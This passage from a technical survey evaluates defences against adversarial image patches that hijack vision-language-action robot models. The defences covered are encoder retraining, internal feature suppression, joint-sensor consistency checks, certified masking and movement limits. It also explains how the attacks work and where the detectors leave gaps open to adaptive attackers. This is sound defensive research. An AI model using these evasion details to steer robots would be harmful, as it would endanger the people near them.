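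The repair does not change the language model or the action head, and its loss does not measure errors in the robot's movement. The loss weights errors in all 4,096 components of an embedding equally, although the movement may depend much more on some directions than on others. A patch that leaves only a small error in the embeddings could therefore still cause a large error in the movement. UADA is suited to finding such patches because its gradient runs through the language model, and it causes the most failures in every suite after the repair.

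A simpler explanation is that the encoder resists EDPA patches better because it was trained on them. UPA doesn't fit this explanation well, because its patches weren't used in training, yet they cause slightly fewer failures than EDPA's. Changing only the encoder cut failures considerably, so the encoder contributes to the weakness, but the results don't show how much of the remaining weakness comes from the encoder and how much from later layers.

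Xu and colleagues' account of the experiment does not make clear whether they computed new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, an adaptive attacker with the new weights could probably do better than the table suggests.

Retraining raises the average failure rate on clean tasks slightly, by about 1.5 points according to the table (Xu and colleagues give 1.6). On Object the rate rose by 5.3 points, an increase of almost half, while on Goal it fell by 4.1. Xu and colleagues also warn that retraining may harm the encoder when a patch covers an important object, because the second term then trains the encoder to represent something it can't see. In LIBERO, where the same layouts recur, the encoder might learn to fill in a hidden bowl from memory, which would help in these tests but possibly mislead the robot in a new scene.

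Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, also retrain only the encoder, but they diagnose the fault differently, arguing that a patch draws the attention that guides the robot's movements away from the relevant objects and onto itself. Their training keeps the encoder's features close to the originals, and also corrects this attention and preserves the geometry of the regions that the instruction refers to. Like Xu and colleagues' repair, theirs adds no computation while the robot is running.

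### Suppressing a patch's trace inside the model

Instead of retraining anything in the VLA, a defender can look for signs of a patch in the model's internal vectors and remove them. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, published in October, tried this on π0.5 and on SmolVLA, a compact open VLA. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each internal vector as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. The defence has three parts:

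1. The researchers switch a UADA patch on and off during ten rollouts and pick the feature whose strength follows the patch most consistently.
2. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise from an earlier or the same layer of the model whether a patch is in view.
3. When the probe detects a patch, the defence subtracts part of the feature from the internal vectors:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \lambda\, z\, d$$

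Here $h$ is an internal vector, $z$ the strength of the feature, $d$ its direction and $\lambda$ the share to remove. Horiba and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.3 in the main experiments. If the probe detects nothing, the vectors stay as they are.

The table gives success rates on the Long suite, each measured over 500 rollouts. In the middle rows, the patch appears for 3 or 10 intervals of ten frames.

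| Patch in view | π0.5 | π0.5, defended | SmolVLA | SmolVLA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.4% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| All the time | 12.4% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The gains are small, and only the one from 26.0% to 32.4% is too large to be easily explained by chance. A patch that stays in view, as a printed one on the table would, still defeats the defended models. π0.5 also has a low baseline here because Horiba and colleagues retrained it to work without the wrist camera.

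Better detection wouldn't solve the problem. Even when the defence was given the exact times the patch was present, success with the patch constantly in view was 7.4%, lower than with no defence. The feature indicates that a patch is there, but most of the patch's effect on movement doesn't seem to pass through it. The feature also isn't specific to attacks. Suppressing it constantly on clean rollouts lowered π0.5's success from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the model's normal behaviour depends on it or on something close to it.

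The defence worked much better against an unoptimised patch. When Horiba and colleagues pasted a picture of a robot gripper into the scene, π0.5's success rate fell to 30.4% with three intervals and 4.4% with ten, well below its rate under UADA. The defence raised these rates to 46.4% and 33.6%. For this test, they had to train the probe on gripper patches. The probe trained on UADA patches detected every UADA and random-noise patch, but only 5.7% of white patches and 2.2% of black ones.

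A detector that depends this much on its training examples could be easy to avoid. Horiba and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker and leave unseen attacks to future work. The defence also lowered SmolVLA's success on clean rollouts by 4.8 points, although a difference that size could be chance.

### Checking the picture against the joints

Wang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a robot's physical structure could expose their arm-like patches, because a joint that appears where the arm can't be must be fake. A defence from November 2026 uses a similar idea. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* compares the arm position that the vision encoder seems to represent with the position measured by the joint sensors.

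The defence is based on an analysis of how patches change the encoder's features. A UADA patch mostly changed the features around it, and the new features there resembled those of a robot arm. The developers call this a "phantom robot" because the effect is similar to adding a second arm to the scene, even though UADA's loss refers only to the movement. By their account, VLA-Hijack interferes with the same perception in the opposite way, by making the real arm fade from the encoder's output. Its loss lowers the similarity between clean and patched features, with the most weight on the squares that contain the arm. The attack also disturbs features across the whole picture, possibly because it is hard to change only the arm's features.

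The check runs on every frame:

1. The joint readings, the manufacturer's model of the arm and the camera's known position determine which squares should contain the wrist and gripper.
2. Each square gets a robot-likeness score, which depends on whether its features fit the typical features of the arm better than those of the background. The typical features come from clean training frames.
3. The scores become shares $\pi_k$ that add up to 1 over all squares. If $d_k$ is the distance from square $k$ to the nearest square where the arm should be, the mismatch is

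$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

If all the robot-likeness lies on the real arm, $D$ is 0. If 10% of it lies on a patch 8 squares away, $D$ is about 2.5 squares, and at 50% it is about 5.7. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence uses the gradient of $D$ to find the squares that contribute most. It then stops the encoder from drawing information from them, one square at a time, until $D$ falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit.

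The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 rollouts per suite. The last row is for an unoptimised picture of a second arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, defended | π0 | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| UADA | 0% | 64.3% | not tested | not tested |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
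| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Second arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The defence requires no retraining and restores most of the success lost to the attack, without measurably reducing performance on clean tasks. On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch and in 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

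These results show that OpenVLA's unchanged weights can still control the arm from the rest of the picture once the patch's squares are cut off. They don't prove the phantom-robot account, because hiding a patch should help however it does harm. The unoptimised second arm is better evidence for that account, since it made OpenVLA fail almost every time. Horiba and colleagues' gripper picture did similar damage to π0.5.

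π0's result is especially informative, because π0 receives the joint angles as an input. It still lost half its success when a second arm appeared, so having the correct reading doesn't mean that the model uses it to overrule the picture. Part of the fault therefore seems to lie in how the model weighs its inputs, which a repair of the encoder alone wouldn't change.

On π0, an older detector called Deep kNN, which uses only the image features, did slightly better than the joint check on the three patch attacks. Its AUROC, the probability that an attacked frame gets a higher score than a clean one, was 0.998 to 1.000, compared with 0.986 to 0.998 for the joint check. The joint check did clearly better on the picture of a second arm, scoring 0.950 to Deep kNN's 0.713, because Deep kNN searches for unusual features and an arm looks normal to it.

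This is the only one of these empirical defences with a direct test against adaptive attackers. In the stronger of two versions, the attacker knows the whole detection rule and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} + \lambda D$$

where $\lambda$ now sets how much the attacker cares about staying undetected. With a small $\lambda$ the patch worked, but the defence detected it. With a large $\lambda$ it was harder to detect but did little more damage than random noise. In the other version, the attacker had to keep the features of the real arm unchanged, with the same outcome. Both tests used UADA patches on OpenVLA and the Spatial suite only, so an attacker with a different loss may do better.

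The developers read the second test as evidence that the attack works by disturbing the arm's features. But they had also found that UADA hardly changes features outside the patch, so keeping the arm's features intact should have barely weakened the attack. Perhaps small changes to the arm's features matter a great deal, or the penalty restricted the attack too much.

The defence also never masks squares where the arm should be, which always count as distance 0. A patch stuck to the gripper, like the one in the DRIFT attack, would therefore be hard to find unless it changed features elsewhere. The developers placed their patches in 50 positions, all at least one square away from the arm. They acknowledge that an attack on how the model represents the objects could leave the arm's features unchanged. Such an attack might be enough to redirect the robot from a carrot to a knife.

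The check also needs accurate camera calibration. Turning the camera by 5 degrees produced a mismatch that the detector separated from normal frames with an AUROC of about 0.95. This helps detect a bumped camera, but the defence may mask harmless parts of the image until someone recalibrates the camera.

### Masks with a guarantee

A defence tested only on known attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack of a given kind, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends certified defences from image classifiers to robot movements. It assumes that the attacker can make any change to one region in each camera view, provided that the region fits in a square of known size.

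The method uses a fixed set of masks, each of which covers part of the picture. The set is complete enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it. The defender doesn't know which one, so the check works in pairs:

1. The model computes an action chunk with one mask on the picture.
2. It computes the chunk again with each possible second mask added.
3. If none of the second masks changes the movement by more than a set tolerance, the robot carries out the chunk from step 1, and the decision counts as certified.
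4. Otherwise the procedure starts again with another first mask.

Suppose the patch is in the lower left corner and only mask 7 covers it. If the model accepts a movement computed with mask 3, the movement must have stayed nearly the same when mask 7 was added. With both masks on, the picture is identical to a clean one with the same masks. The accepted movement is therefore close to one the patch can't have influenced, whatever the patch looks like.

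Requiring exact agreement would be too strict for continuous movements, so Lu and colleagues set a tolerance using clean rollouts. They first measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the movement, since a mask over the bowl affects it more than one over an empty corner. For each further clean rollout, they calculate the smallest tolerance at which every decision would pass. With 99 such rollouts and an accepted rejection rate of 10%, the tolerance is the 90th smallest of these values. A new clean rollout has at most a 10% chance of failing the check if it resembles the calibration rollouts. Rejecting fewer clean rollouts requires a larger tolerance, which weakens the certificate.

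The certificate guarantees only that the movement is close to what the model would do with two parts of a clean picture hidden. If those parts contain the bowl, that movement may be wrong. The guarantee extends to success only if the robot would also complete the task with such masks on. This could be hard for OpenVLA, which already did much worse with Pang and colleagues' plain grey square in view.

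If no first mask passes, the robot carries out the most consistent movement found, without a guarantee. An attacker who can't steer a certified movement may still be able to make the check fail. The proof doesn't cover two patches in the same view, changes to the whole picture, or altered instructions.

The check also takes a lot of computation. With ten masks, one decision takes between 12 and 111 runs of the model, depending on how soon a mask passes. At OpenVLA's speed, that would be 2 to 18 seconds per movement if the runs happen one after another. Models that predict action chunks make fewer decisions, so they need to run the check less often.

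### Limits on the movement itself

A defender can also leave the model as it is and restrict what the arm may do. Wang and colleagues list the usual measures for robots that work near people, such as limits on force and speed, zones the arm may not enter, and sensors that react to a collision. They note that these measures mainly address hazards that arise without an attacker.

Unlike a learned detector, a fixed limit such as a speed cap has no gradient for a patch to exploit. Such limits should help most against the extreme movements UADA aims for. They would do little against DRIFT's early closing of the gripper or against a freezing attack, because the arm could stay within every limit while the task fails.
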